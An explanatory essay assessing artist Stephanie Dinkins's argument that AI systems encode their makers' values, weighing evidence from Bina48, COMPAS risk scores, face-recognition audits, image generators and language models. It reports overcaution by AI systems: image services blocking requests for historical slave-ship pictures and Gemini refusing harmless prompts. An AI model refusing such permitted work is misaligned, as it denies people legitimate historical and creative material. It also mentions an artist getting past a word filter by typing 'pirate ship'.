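# Stephanie Dinkins's argument that AI systems encode the values and blind spots of their makers

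## What does Dinkins say AI takes from the people who make it?

Stephanie Dinkins is an American artist who has worked with artificial intelligence (AI) since 2014. She holds the Kusama chair in art at Stony Brook University in New York State. Her work includes filmed conversations with a robot, a chatbot built from family interviews, installations and neighborhood workshops. In 2023 she won the first LG Guggenheim Award, for artists who work with technology, and became a senior fellow of AI2050, a program of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences.

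In essays, talks and interviews, Dinkins has argued that AI systems carry the assumptions, gaps and priorities of the people who build them. She says those people are few and rather alike, so the communities that have to live with the systems, especially Black communities, should help shape them. "Makers" here means the people and companies that design, train, test and release a system, as well as whoever sets its goals and pays for it.

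### How makers' choices get into a system

An older kind of program follows rules that somebody typed in, but most of what is now called AI relies on machine learning. Makers gather a large body of examples, the training data, and the system picks up patterns from it. The system starts with a great many adjustable numbers set more or less at random. It receives an example, such as a photograph, and produces a guess. A formula measures how far the guess is from the answer the makers want, and a procedure adjusts the numbers to make the next guess slightly less wrong. After millions of these corrections, the numbers amount to a kind of summary of the examples. A system can learn to recognize faces this way without anyone writing down what a face looks like. In *FAQs and Glossary*, Dinkins (2025) defines training data as the raw material that teaches a system how to function, and adds that if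 the data lacks diversity or nuance, the system will reflect that absence.

People still make many decisions while building an AI system. Dinkins mentions most of the decisions below, but she does not present them as a sequence, so the order here is only for convenience.

- Which data. When Dinkins needed base data for her chatbot, meaning a general body of language on which to lay her family's interviews, people suggested Wikipedia. She objected, in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, that Wikipedia "gatekeeps in very specific ways".
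- Which labels. Somebody decides what the categories are and what belongs in each. Her glossary mentions the difference between a wedding sari and a white gown. A labeling scheme that files only white gowns under "wedding dress" loses the sari before any training begins.
- Which goal. The formula has to reward something, and behind it stands whatever the company wants the product to achieve.
- Which tests. Suppose makers try a system on 900 people from one group and 100 from another, and it gets 45 of the first and 30 of the second wrong. The overall error rate is 7.5%, which sounds tolerable, but the smaller group's rate is 30% against 5% for the larger. The kind of error matters too. The false positive rate is the share of people without a trait whom a system wrongly marks as having it, and it can differ between groups even when overall accuracy does not.
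- Which filters. Makers block some words and subjects after training. In a piece for the Rockefeller Foundation in August 2023, Dinkins compared the content rules of image generators to "a giant ax" that cuts away history along with the offense.

To encode an assumption is to build it into a system at any of these points, intentionally or not, in a way that shapes what the system does. A default is what a system produces when the user leaves something unspecified, such as the race of "a woman" in a generated picture.

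### The 2018 essay

Dinkins's fullest early statement of this argument is an essay on the website of the Santa Fe Art Institute, which runs artists' residencies in New Mexico. The essay is undated, but her remark that she became interested in AI four years earlier, when she set out to befriend a robot, places it in 2018. She predicts that within ten years an algorithm, a set of precise and reusable steps for completing a task, will very likely play a part in most decisions, big or small. She asks what happens when "a relatively small, insular subset of society" encodes systems that everyone else must use.

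Dinkins then asks more questions and offers no figures on who works in AI or what they build. But her questions contain three distinct claims, each describing a problem that would need a different fix.

One of Dinkins's worries is that the people who write the code do not "know, care about, or actively consider" the needs and traumas that their work touches. Of these failings, only indifference is much of an accusation, and in other interviews from the period she leans toward the milder explanation of ignorance or inattention. She told Conversation Project NYC, in *A Conversation With Stephanie Dinkins* (2018), that everyone has biases and that a company which is less inclusive than it could be will inevitably have "blind spots". In the Ford Foundation's *Conversations with a robot*, a short film from about the same time, she puts part of the blame on education, since few engineers and computer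 scientists learn much ethics. On this account, decent people can still build a bad system because none of them has a reason to notice what is missing.

Dinkins's worry about data applies no matter who builds the system. She asks what follows if decisions rest on biased records and on "histories based on unjust principles". A system that learns from past decisions will tend to repeat them, and her most frequent example is software that advises judges on sentencing. A team of thoughtful programmers from every background could train a system on such records and get much the same result, unless they changed the records or the goal.

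Dinkins's remaining claim is about purpose. She asks what happens when makers code systems "for profit instead of a kind and supportive society". In her account of the data, she also lists misdeeds people committed to preserve wealth among the things the code may draw on. In a short statement for The New York Times that year, Dinkins (2018) argued in *Five Artificial Intelligence Insiders in Their Own Words* that the current thinking behind AI is too limited and should reach beyond search, social media, security and shopping. Near the end of the Santa Fe essay, she combines all three claims into one test for companies, asking whether their code and data empower the whole population of the planet or fill the pockets of a homogeneous few. She suggests that anyone who cannot answer should perhaps not use the systems.

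Dinkins compares the people who write AI's code to the men who wrote the Declaration of Independence. She describes those men as a small white group who were said to act for the whole nation and who did not extend the Declaration's rights to "folks like me", by which she means women, Black people and slaves. The comparison rests on a play on words a few lines earlier, where she speaks of people "writing the rules" and decides to call the rules code.

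The analogy holds in that a few people write rules in universal terms for a population that had no say, and the omission outlasts them. But the men who kept slavery in place knew what they were doing, and many of them defended it, while much of what troubles Dinkins about software requires no such decision. The analogy also understates her case, because code is harder to challenge than the Declaration. Anyone can read the Declaration, and abolitionists quoted it against the country that had adopted it. In a 2020 essay, which Mitra (2024) reprints in *On Love & Data*, Dinkins likewise sets "all men are created equal" against the power relations that American law upholds. But as she notes in the Santa Fe essay, companies often keep their algorithms secret, and in many cases even the designers are not sure how they work.

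### From the diagnosis to the demand

Dinkins concludes that people of color, disabled people, LGBTQIA people, women and others whom AI is likely to harm must find ways to take part in the "creation, training, and testing" of these systems. She adds that AI is "still in flux", so there is still time to do this.

Dinkins's points about coders, data and profit don't by themselves show why the affected people should take part. A reader could accept them all and ask instead for stricter laws, better-educated engineers (which she also wants), or no system at all. Dinkins gives one reason for participation in an earlier op-ed, *Artificial Intelligence Is A Human Problem*, written around 2016 or 2017. She writes that people of color and others "inherently understand the need for inclusion", and that having them help to design, produce and test a system is the "easiest way" to address its biases.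 "Inherently" is too strong. Living with a system's mistakes gives a person a motive to look for them and often some idea of where to look, but it guarantees neither, and one Black engineer cannot represent the whole range of Black lives. A weaker, testable claim would be enough for her argument, namely that a team that includes such people is more likely to catch certain errors.

The Declaration also suggests, though Dinkins does not spell it out, that people should have a say in the rules they live under. If so, they have another reason to take part in building AI, one that holds even if a more varied team would build the same product.

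Dinkins says that people do not have to program to take part in AI. Her op-ed ends with four kinds of action, under the headings "Recognize it", "Call it out", "Disrupt it" and "Make it". They include noticing where AI enters one's day, reporting faults to the press or elected officials, learning which keywords get an application past an automated gatekeeper, and training a small system of one's own. Most of this requires no technical skill, but it also leaves the makers in charge, so it falls some way short of helping to create, train and test their systems.

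Dinkins's simplest demonstration comes from a workshop where young people built chatbots with Dialogflow, an online tool, and talked about what it means for a machine to answer in their own language rather than in the voice of Siri, Apple's assistant. Some of the girls put in "yo momma" jokes, which mock someone else's mother. Dinkins was delighted, and says in Culture Trip's *Meet the Artist Challenging Human Bias in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the girls learned from the jokes that "what you put into the system is what comes out".

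This is a good lesson for a beginner, though the link between what goes in and what comes out is unusually direct in this tool. In a basic Dialogflow chatbot, the builder types in sample questions and writes the replies, and the software matches a user's question to the right reply. The chatbot therefore told the jokes the girls had put into it, and the girls were both its makers and its source of data. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's general chatbots, generates sentences from patterns in an enormous body of text by strangers, and its makers then tune it toward the behavior they want. What goes in still governs what comes out, but no one can point to the line responsible, and most of the people who wrote the text did not choose it for the model.

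### From programmers to stories

Dinkins has changed her emphasis over the years. In the op-ed, she focuses on programmers. Her main example is from 2015, when Google's photo software tagged a picture of two Black friends as gorillas. She attributes this to "a largely homogeneous pool of programmers" who applied a limited dataset. She gives no evidence about that team or its data, and the incident alone cannot show which was at fault. She also quotes the researcher Kate Crawford, who wrote *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* for The New York Times, on AI reflecting the values of its creators. In the Santa Fe essay, Dinkins again focuses on programmers, saying that nobody should develop code in silos staffed by "homogeneous pools of programmers".

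By about 2021, Dinkins is paying more attention to data. In *Building Care into Data*, a conversation with fellow artist Rasheed, she says that makers who pull data from everywhere end up describing people by "the lowest common denominator". This differs from the complaint about a limited dataset. More data would help a photo system trained on too few Black faces, but it may not help a system trained on so much general material that whatever is particular to a community gets averaged away.

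Dinkins told O’Dwyer (2023, *In ‘Conversations with Bina48’*) that training an AI means giving it stories, much as people tell them to one another. She likes to say that "our stories are our algorithms", by which she means, as she explained to Schmidt Sciences, that communities repeat their stories until these become systems that guide how people act. On this view, the many people who can't write software could still contribute to AI by telling stories.

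Her 2025 project in Brooklyn, a shipping container where passers-by told stories to an image-generating system, put this into practice. In the project's FAQ, she writes that AI "is not neutral" and that it inherits and amplifies the hierarchies in its training data. She also says that the project "isn't about fixing AI by adding 'diverse voices'" and that the systems need reimagining "from the data up". This is a real shift from the op-ed, where diverse participation was the easiest way to deal with bias. She also wants to change the terms on which people contribute. Their stories go into a data commons, a collection that people build by consent and hold for shared use, and that no company owns.

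Dinkins still cares about representation. In March 2026, in Scientific American's *She asked a robot about race. The answer scared her*, she asked what it would look like "if the data used mimicked global population". Taken literally, that would not give her what she wants, because Black Americans make up well under one percent of the world's people. A dataset in strict proportion would include very little about them, possibly written by outsiders. Her other remarks suggest that she cares more about who writes the data than about how much of it each group gets. In the same interview she objects that AI systems are probably using definitions that "did not come from the communities being defined". A few months earlier, talking with Leeman in *Stephanie Dinkins*, she distinguished the story other people tell about you from the one you have lived.

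Dinkins does not say why programmers became less prominent in her argument. The reason may be partly technical, since individual programmers have less influence over systems that learn from vast collections of text and images. Her view of institutions may also have played a part. Asked in Beyond Noise's *Stephanie Dinkins* how the values behind AI could change, she called for broader education, then remarked that even well-educated and well-meaning people inside a large institution find what they want to do "curtailed by the idea of being efficient and making money". If so, her earlier complaint about profit also counts against her earlier remedy, because hiring different programmers will achieve little while the goal stays the same.

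## Do a robot, sentencing software and image generators bear her out?

Dinkins argues mostly from examples, and three recur in her talks and interviews: a robot, the software that scores criminal defendants, and the image generators she uses in her own work. Researchers have studied the scoring software in great detail and the image generators to some extent, but the evidence about the robot comes mainly from Dinkins herself.

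### Bina48

In 2014, Dinkins set out to befriend Bina48, a robot in the form of a talking bust of a dark-skinned woman. It is modeled on Bina Rothblatt, who co-founded a foundation that promotes the idea of one day uploading human minds into robots. Dinkins came across it on YouTube while teaching. She told O'Dwyer that most of the people she saw talking to it were white, and that she wondered how a Black woman had become the face of such advanced technology. She began traveling to Vermont to film her own conversations with it.

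The robot's answers come from a narrow source. According to Buffalo AKG Art Museum's *Conversations with Bina48*, the robot uses voice recognition to take in a question and AI to generate a reply based on Rothblatt's recorded ideas and memories. In the Ford Foundation film, Dinkins asks the robot whether it knows racism. It describes an incident at a Baptist college in 1983–84, when people told Rothblatt to stay out of sight because wealthy donors who "definitely don't want to see a dark face" were coming.

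This answer is vivid, so Dinkins's overall verdict is a little surprising. She told Scientific American that some of the robot's answers "felt flat", and that on race it lacked the depth and nuance she expected from a Black woman figure. Both can be true, since a system can repeat a strong memory and have little to add when someone asks what it means. But she gives no example of a flat answer to compare with this one.

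Bina48's flat answers about race may also reflect the limits of conversational software of that period, which might have given thin answers on almost any subject. The robot was muddled about many other things, and in one conversation it called itself a human, a robot and a mammal. Before blaming a neglect of race in particular, one would want to compare these answers with its answers on other topics about which Rothblatt had recorded a similar amount. Dinkins reports no such comparison.

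Dinkins reports that the robot was modeled on a Black woman and that its programmers included a Black man, which complicates her case. She also thinks the people behind it had very good intentions, and she reasons that if they produced something flat, people who never consider these questions will do worse. That inference depends on whether she is right about why the robot is flat.

Bina48 is better evidence for Dinkins's worry about data than for her worry about coders. In the film she grants that the robot is "pretty true to the person in a lot of ways" but objects that it is "one representative specimen". One woman's memories can't represent Black women in general, however faithfully a team records them. The case also counts against her early faith in diverse participation, since a Black programmer had already worked on the robot. Dinkins doesn't say what he worked on or how much say he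 had, so more diverse participation, or more authority for those participants, might have helped.

### Sentencing software

Dinkins calls the effect of sentencing software a "Black tax". In the Scientific American interview, she said people are "automatically getting more time just by being Black". She told Leeman that courts have already locked up a disproportionate number of Black people, and that software drawing on that record pushes toward longer sentences now.

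Her source is *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the news organization ProPublica. It examined COMPAS, a product of the company Northpointe that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. COMPAS gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10, labeling 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The score is based on 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. According to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, the inputs include education and employment, but the company kept its calculations secret.

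ProPublica could still check the scores against what happened next. It obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request, matched them to court records, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It treated any score above "low" as a prediction that the person would reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the results for 7,214 defendants:

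- Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had wrongly marked 45% of the Black defendants as higher risk, against 23% of the white defendants. These are the false positive rates.
- Among people with a new arrest, it had wrongly marked 28% of the Black defendants as low risk, against 48% of the white defendants.
- Among people it had marked as higher risk, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants had a new arrest.

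Northpointe based its defense on the last of these comparisons. A given label meant about the same thing whatever the defendant's race, so the company considered the scores equally predictive and therefore fair. Other researchers sided with Northpointe, and *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to the article, concludes that ProPublica failed to show racial bias in COMPAS.

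Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings occur together whenever the groups have different rearrest rates. In an invented example with two groups of 1,000 defendants, police rearrest 500 people in group A and 300 in group B. In both groups, 60% of the people the tool flags are later rearrested, and the tool flags 60% of the people who are rearrested.

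| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New arrest | 500 | 300 |
| New arrest, flagged (60%) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 200 | 120 |
| No new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

Someone in group A who stays out of trouble is more than twice as likely to get a false flag as someone in group B who does the same. Chouldechova's general formula is:

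False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group with a new arrest, PPV is the share of flagged people with a new arrest, and FNR is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool missed. PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, so the whole gap comes from p/(1 − p), which is 1 for group A and 3/7 for group B. In the Broward data, p was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

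Nobody can avoid this through programming. If the makers insist on a 17% false positive rate for group A too, and still want 60% of flagged people to have a new arrest, the tool can flag only about 214 people in group A. The inequality then moves from false positives to missed cases, with the tool missing roughly 74% of the people in group A who have a new arrest, against 40% in group B.

So the disparity ProPublica found can arise without a prejudiced or careless programmer. But the tool's makers and the courts that buy it still have to decide which kind of equality matters most, and they can't do that by arithmetic. A judge who worries about detaining harmless people will care about false positives, while an official who wants a score of 7 to mean the same risk for everybody will side with Northpointe.

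The makers also decide what to predict. COMPAS uses arrests to stand in for crimes, because nobody has a full record of those. Suppose that 600 people in each of the invented groups commit a new offense, and police arrest 500 of them in group A but only 300 in group B. The groups now behave identically, yet the tool flags 500 people in one and 300 in the other, and it still looks equally accurate for both when checked against arrests. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) makes the general point that a risk tool that predicts arrests accurately can look unbiased while hiding a difference in policing.

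Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, conclude that COMPAS is biased as a measure of reoffending but not of rearrest. Their evidence is clearest for drugs, where they cite survey data putting Black people at 12.5% of illegal users but 29% of drug arrests. They also found that a standard predictive model widened the racial gap in the COMPAS data by 10.66 percentage points. Their case is weaker for crime as a whole. They say there is no evidence that Black people offend at a significantly higher rate, but acknowledge that there is no reliable data on who commits crimes, so it is hard to say how much of the gap in rearrests comes from policing.

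Some of the gap may also come from what happens to people after they get a score. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), a reanalysis of the COMPAS data, detects no racial disparity within risk groups over short follow-up periods. It suggests that housing, employment and social support may shape outcomes over longer ones. If so, better software alone would not fix the whole problem.

All this supports Dinkins's worry about biased records, although she describes past sentences feeding into present ones, and the records that matter most here are of arrests. It also supports her worry about makers, if their choices about what a system should aim for and how to evaluate it matter more than their attitudes.

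"Automatically getting more time" is harder to defend. Broward County mainly used the scores to decide whom to release before trial, so ProPublica's figures don't measure sentences, and a judge still decides what to do with a score. The best evidence on sentencing comes from Virginia, which introduced a different risk tool in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares people whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff. Those who barely qualified as low risk were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score affected sentences, but fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for an alternative to jail or prison got one, and judges were often lenient with young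 defendants despite their high scores.

Black defendants in Virginia had substantially higher scores, as Dinkins would expect. But Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the tool had increased racial disparities in sentencing across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths. Judges had already been sentencing Black defendants more harshly without it. Racial disparities did grow in the courts where the tool seemed to have the most influence. Black defendants' higher scores explain part of that increase, and the rest arose because judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high scores.

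*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes research that found something similar in Kentucky, where judges using a pretrial tool ignored its recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which increased the racial disparity in releases. Black defendants in these courts did fare worse after the software arrived, so Dinkins is right about the direction of the effect. But she is wrong that it is automatic, and "because a machine said so" understates the judges' responsibility. They did not build the tool or supply its data, and they could apply even a perfectly fair score unequally.

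### Image generators

Dinkins has first-hand experience with image generators. They learn from captioned pictures which visual patterns go with which words, then make a new picture to fit the user's prompt. Their defaults tend to follow whatever was common in those pictures, unless the makers have adjusted them.

From about 2016, Dinkins asked image generators for pictures of Black women smiling or crying. One of the first results was a pinkish humanoid in a black cloak. In The Star's *AI bias as clear as black and white* (2023), a syndicated New York Times story, she said the technology had improved, but it still often mangled faces and hair whether she typed "Black woman" or "African American woman". Other artists had similar trouble. Linda Dounia Rebeiz asked OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for buildings in Dakar, her hometown and Senegal's capital, and got ruins and desert instead of the city's coastal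 homes.

Dinkins later told Beyond Noise that her old prompt about a Black woman crying now returns pictures almost indistinguishable from reality, which largely resolves one of her complaints. She still objects to what image generators produce when a prompt doesn't mention race. In Stony Brook University's *If We Don’t, Who Will?* (2025), she said that almost anything she enters "gives me a white person back" unless she works on the prompt and adjusts the model. Her workarounds include combining descriptors ("a woman who is black, brown, peach") and searching cosmetics databases for the words people use for skin tones.

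She was describing a customized open-source model, but a large test of two commercial systems found much the same thing. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) ran four plain prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", 400 times each on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. A facial analysis program labeled 96.4% of the 3,200 faces white. It labeled none of the faces from Google's system Black, and only 38 of the 1,600 from OpenAI's.

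Software that guesses race from faces makes mistakes, so Balestri also measured skin color directly, after correcting for lighting. For OpenAI's system, about nine in ten faces fell into the two lightest of six skin types, and none fell into the two darkest. Google's faces covered a wider range. For "a person", more than half were in the third type and another 17.5% in the fourth, so "white" may not accurately describe some of them. The evidence for a light-skinned default is strong for OpenAI's system and somewhat weaker for Google's. Both systems were the latest public versions in late January 2026, and companies update them often.

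The two systems had opposite defaults for gender. The classifier labeled 94% of the people in Google's images as women and 71% of those in OpenAI's as men. Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for an older male bias, but he tested the systems from the outside and could not check. Whatever the cause, such a wide gap suggests that the defaults do not simply reflect the world and that the makers could have changed them.

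Dinkins is wary of how makers have tried to correct for bias, though. While making digital works about how okra reached North America with enslaved people and settlers, she asked a service called Replicate for pictures of slave ships, and it blocked the request. She got an approximation by typing "pirate ship". The artist Auriea Harvey also tried to generate images of slave ships, using Midjourney, and received a warning that it would suspend her account if she continued. Dinkins told The Star that someone is evidently trying to correct for bias, but that the correction removes a piece of history. "I find those erasures as dangerous as any bias", she said.

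That comparison is too strong as a general rule, since a blocked picture does less harm than a wrongful detention. But the blocked request shows the flaw in filtering by topic or word. Companies have a reason to stop people from joking about slavery, but a filter that checks only the words can't distinguish those people from an artist telling the history of okra. In her piece for the Rockefeller Foundation, where she compared these rules to an ax, Dinkins says that as a maker she would be far more specific. She asks how anyone could refer to what people did and said in the past if a system banned every use of the n-word. Her alternative would require the system, or a person, to judge context, which is slower and more expensive than using a list of banned words. The problem remained when she spoke to Beyond Noise, where she described another refusal to draw a slave ship as "a hole in history".

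Six months after the Rockefeller piece, Google made a much more public mistake of this kind. In February 2024 it gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate pictures of people, and about three weeks later it withdrew the feature. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and the system's apparent refusal to make pictures of white people. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke".

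Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave Google's explanation. Because Google has users all over the world, it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people when asked for, say, football players. The tuning failed to account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan, then a senior vice president, did not describe the tuning in detail. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, has explained one possible method: the system rewrites the prompt before generating an image, so that "a group of pedestrians" becomes "a diverse group of pedestrians". Such a rule would also diversify a group of German soldiers in 1943 if it were applied without regard to context.

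The episode fits Dinkins's warning about crude corrections well, and her broader thesis less neatly. Google encoded a value close to one of hers, that a product for the whole world should show the whole world, and it had a blind spot about history. But if an all-white default and a Black Nazi soldier both count as evidence that makers' values get into their systems, then almost any error would count. The thesis is more informative when it predicts whom the errors will tend to leave out, and the 2026 audit is better evidence on that question.

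The audit also suggests that the 2024 correction did not carry over to everything Google sells. Two years after Gemini added Black people to images where they did not belong, a newer Google generator was asked 1,600 times for an ordinary person and produced no one the classifier recognized as Black. Balestri used Google's interface for software developers, while the 2024 tuning applied to the Gemini app, so people using the app may see a different mix.

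## Does it matter who builds a system, or only what data it learns from?

When Dinkins complains about the small, insular group behind AI, she could mean the builders themselves, whose race, sex and upbringing affect what they notice. She could also mean their employers' goals, which shape a product regardless of who writes the code. She often doesn't distinguish between the two, but a company can hire a more varied staff without changing its goals, and vice versa.

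If she means the builders themselves, she is right that Black workers are scarce, at least in the United States. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission reported in *High Tech, Low Inclusion* (2024) that Black workers held 7.4% of high-tech jobs in 2022, against 11.6% of all jobs. That count covers technical occupations in every industry, so it is weak evidence about the much smaller teams that train large AI models. It also doesn't show that the shortage makes the products worse. Testing that would require cases where the builders differ but the data is the same, or the reverse.

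### Software that analyzes faces

Dinkins relies on other people's research here. Joy Buolamwini began testing face-analysis systems as a graduate student at MIT. In the interview *AI Facial Recognition Systems Work the Worst for Black Women*, she describes collecting photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and finding that the systems did worst on darker-skinned women, "people most like me".

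For *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii labeled 1,270 faces as male or female. The products mislabeled between 20.8% and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. They also found that lighter-skinned people made up about 80% and 86% of two standard collections of test faces, so a product could score well on either collection and still fail often on darker faces.

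A follow-up audit gives better evidence for separating the influence of builders from that of data. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported that all three companies had released new versions within seven months, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The companies are unlikely to have replaced many engineers in that time, so much the same people probably built a better product once they had a public reason to. The follow-up also tested Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, and their systems misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of the darker-skinned women, respectively. The comparison is imperfect because those two companies have no baseline from the first audit, and the other three knew what sort of test to expect.

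But Buolamwini, who ran the audit, is a Black woman for whom such systems worked badly. This fits the weaker version of Dinkins's claim, that people who live with a system's mistakes are more likely to look for them. She didn't work for any of the companies, though, so the case supports outside testing at least as well as it supports changes in hiring.

Guessing someone's sex from a photograph is also a different task from recognizing who the person is. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, complained that people widely cited studies of sex classification as evidence about face recognition. A recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold set by the system's owner, the system declares a match. A false positive is a match between photographs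 of two different people, which can let an impostor through a checkpoint or lead to a false accusation.

Older evidence suggests that the accuracy of face recognition depends on where its developers are. In *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips and colleagues (2011) combined eight algorithms from Western countries into one and five from East Asian countries into another. At the strict settings that most security uses need, the Western algorithm recognized white faces more accurately than East Asian faces, and the East Asian algorithm did the reverse. People also tend to recognize faces of their own race more accurately.

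A far bigger 2019 test by Grother and his co-authors at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and used 18.27 million photographs. With good-quality photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and least common for Eastern Europeans, and rates could differ between countries by a factor of 100. The disadvantage for East Asians was reversed in a number of algorithms developed in China.

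A developer's location could affect accuracy in several ways, so this result is weaker evidence that builders matter than it first appears. Chinese developers may have had more East Asian photographs to train on, noticed errors on faces like their own sooner, or had customers who would not tolerate such errors. Grother and colleagues treat location as a stand-in for the training data, though they did not try to establish causes. They also mention that developers who entered NIST's tests, whatever their background, mainly wanted to reduce missed matches overall, so they had less reason to even out false positives. Some did so anyway, including the French company Idemia, which supplied a search algorithm with no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

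Face recognition has improved a great deal since then, but differences between groups remain. In *Face Recognition*, a talk given in June, Grother (2026) showed results for one algorithm comparing different men aged 20 to 35 who were born in the same country. At a single fixed threshold, it wrongly matched about 1 pair in 24,000 for Poland and 1 in 1,550 for Ghana, roughly 15 times as many. The algorithm comes from Innovatrics, a Slovak company, but this result can't settle whether the gap is another case of home advantage, because Eastern Europeans had the lowest false match rates with most algorithms in 2019, including those from elsewhere. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, which tracks these differences, lists too few training photographs of a group as one possible cause.

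### An experiment with 400 engineers

The best way to separate the influence of builders from that of data is to give different builders the same data. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) did this in *Biased Programmers?* with about 400 machine learning engineers. Most were taking a university bootcamp, where the task counted as graded homework, and 60 were freelancers. Each wrote a program to predict people's math test scores from biographical details like those on a job application. The researchers then ran the programs on 20,000 new people whose real scores they knew. They also tested whether the predictions changed between pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender.

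They assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

- The first got a skewed sample of the population. *Biased Programmers or Biased Data* (2020), a shorter account of the experiment, calls it a "dataset of convenience", made up of people who fit common expectations about who is good at math.
- The second got a representative sample.
- The third got the skewed sample and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
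- The fourth got the skewed sample, the reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting for a skewed sample.

Biased predictions came mostly from biased data. About a third of the benefit of the better data came from engineers working longer and responding more to rewards for accuracy when they had it. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making the errors less scattered rather than by removing bias. The guide reduced bias for engineers who understood it, but most didn't follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

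Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, minority engineers, or engineers with low scores on a test of unconscious bias about gender and careers wrote less biased programs. This result is the most direct evidence against Dinkins's early view that diverse participation is the easiest way to deal with bias, and it agrees with what little can be learned from Bina48's mixed team.

The experiment did find a different benefit from a mixed team. Engineers from the same demographic group, especially men, tended to make the same mistakes. Averaging a man's and a woman's predictions therefore canceled out more errors than averaging two men's.

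A little algebra shows why this helps and where it stops helping. Suppose two engineers' programs both predict scores for women that are b points too low on average. Each program also makes errors that vary from woman to woman, with variance σ², and the correlation between the two programs' errors is ρ. If someone averages the two predictions, the expected squared error is:

b² + σ²(1 + ρ)/2

If b = 5 and σ = 10 (invented numbers), one program alone has an expected squared error of 125. Averaging two programs that make similar mistakes (ρ = 0.8) lowers it to 115, and averaging two that make different ones (ρ = 0.2) lowers it to 85. The 25 from b² remains in every case. If both engineers learned from the same skewed sample and neither corrected for it, their average will still underrate women by 5 points, however different the engineers are.

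Some press coverage missed this distinction. VentureBeat's headline, *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, suggests that white men wrote the most biased programs, but the article says that individually, everyone was about equally biased.

The experiment doesn't settle the question, for two reasons. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, or around 20 people across four groups. A real difference between Black engineers and the rest could easily have gone unnoticed, so the result is stronger evidence about gender than about the question Dinkins cares about most. The engineers also had no say over the task or the sample, which the researchers chose. In a company, somebody decides which records to buy, what to predict and when the product is good enough to sell. The finding that data matters more than programmers therefore leaves open how much it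 matters who chooses the data.

### Language models and their makers' politics

With large language models, researchers can compare companies instead of individual engineers. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues compared 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. In late 2024 they asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, without hinting that they were interested in its opinion. In a new conversation, they showed the model the description it had written and asked it to rate, on a five-point scale, how positively the text portrayed the person. They repeated this in up to six languages, depending on which ones the model supported, then grouped the people by the causes they were known for.

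Western models rated people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups more favorably. The widest contrast was between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favorably, while the Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, with some exceptions. But this comparison changes both the language and the maker, and language alone made a considerable difference.

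Differences between models from the same country are more informative, because nationality and language can't explain them. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was the most favorable to figures associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok leaned toward national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. In China, Alibaba's model was more internationally oriented than Baidu's, which Buyl and colleagues connect to the markets each company was targeting. Company strategy is a more natural explanation for these differences than the makeup of the staff, although nobody measured either.

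The title of Buyl and colleagues' paper goes further than its evidence. They did not survey the creators' beliefs, and they say they could not identify causes because companies disclose too little about how they build their models. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, was more careful in Dolan (2026), *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, saying that the models line up with the views people commonly attribute to their creators. The study's list of people also included many Westerners and few Africans, and one language model assigned all the political labels without a systematic check.

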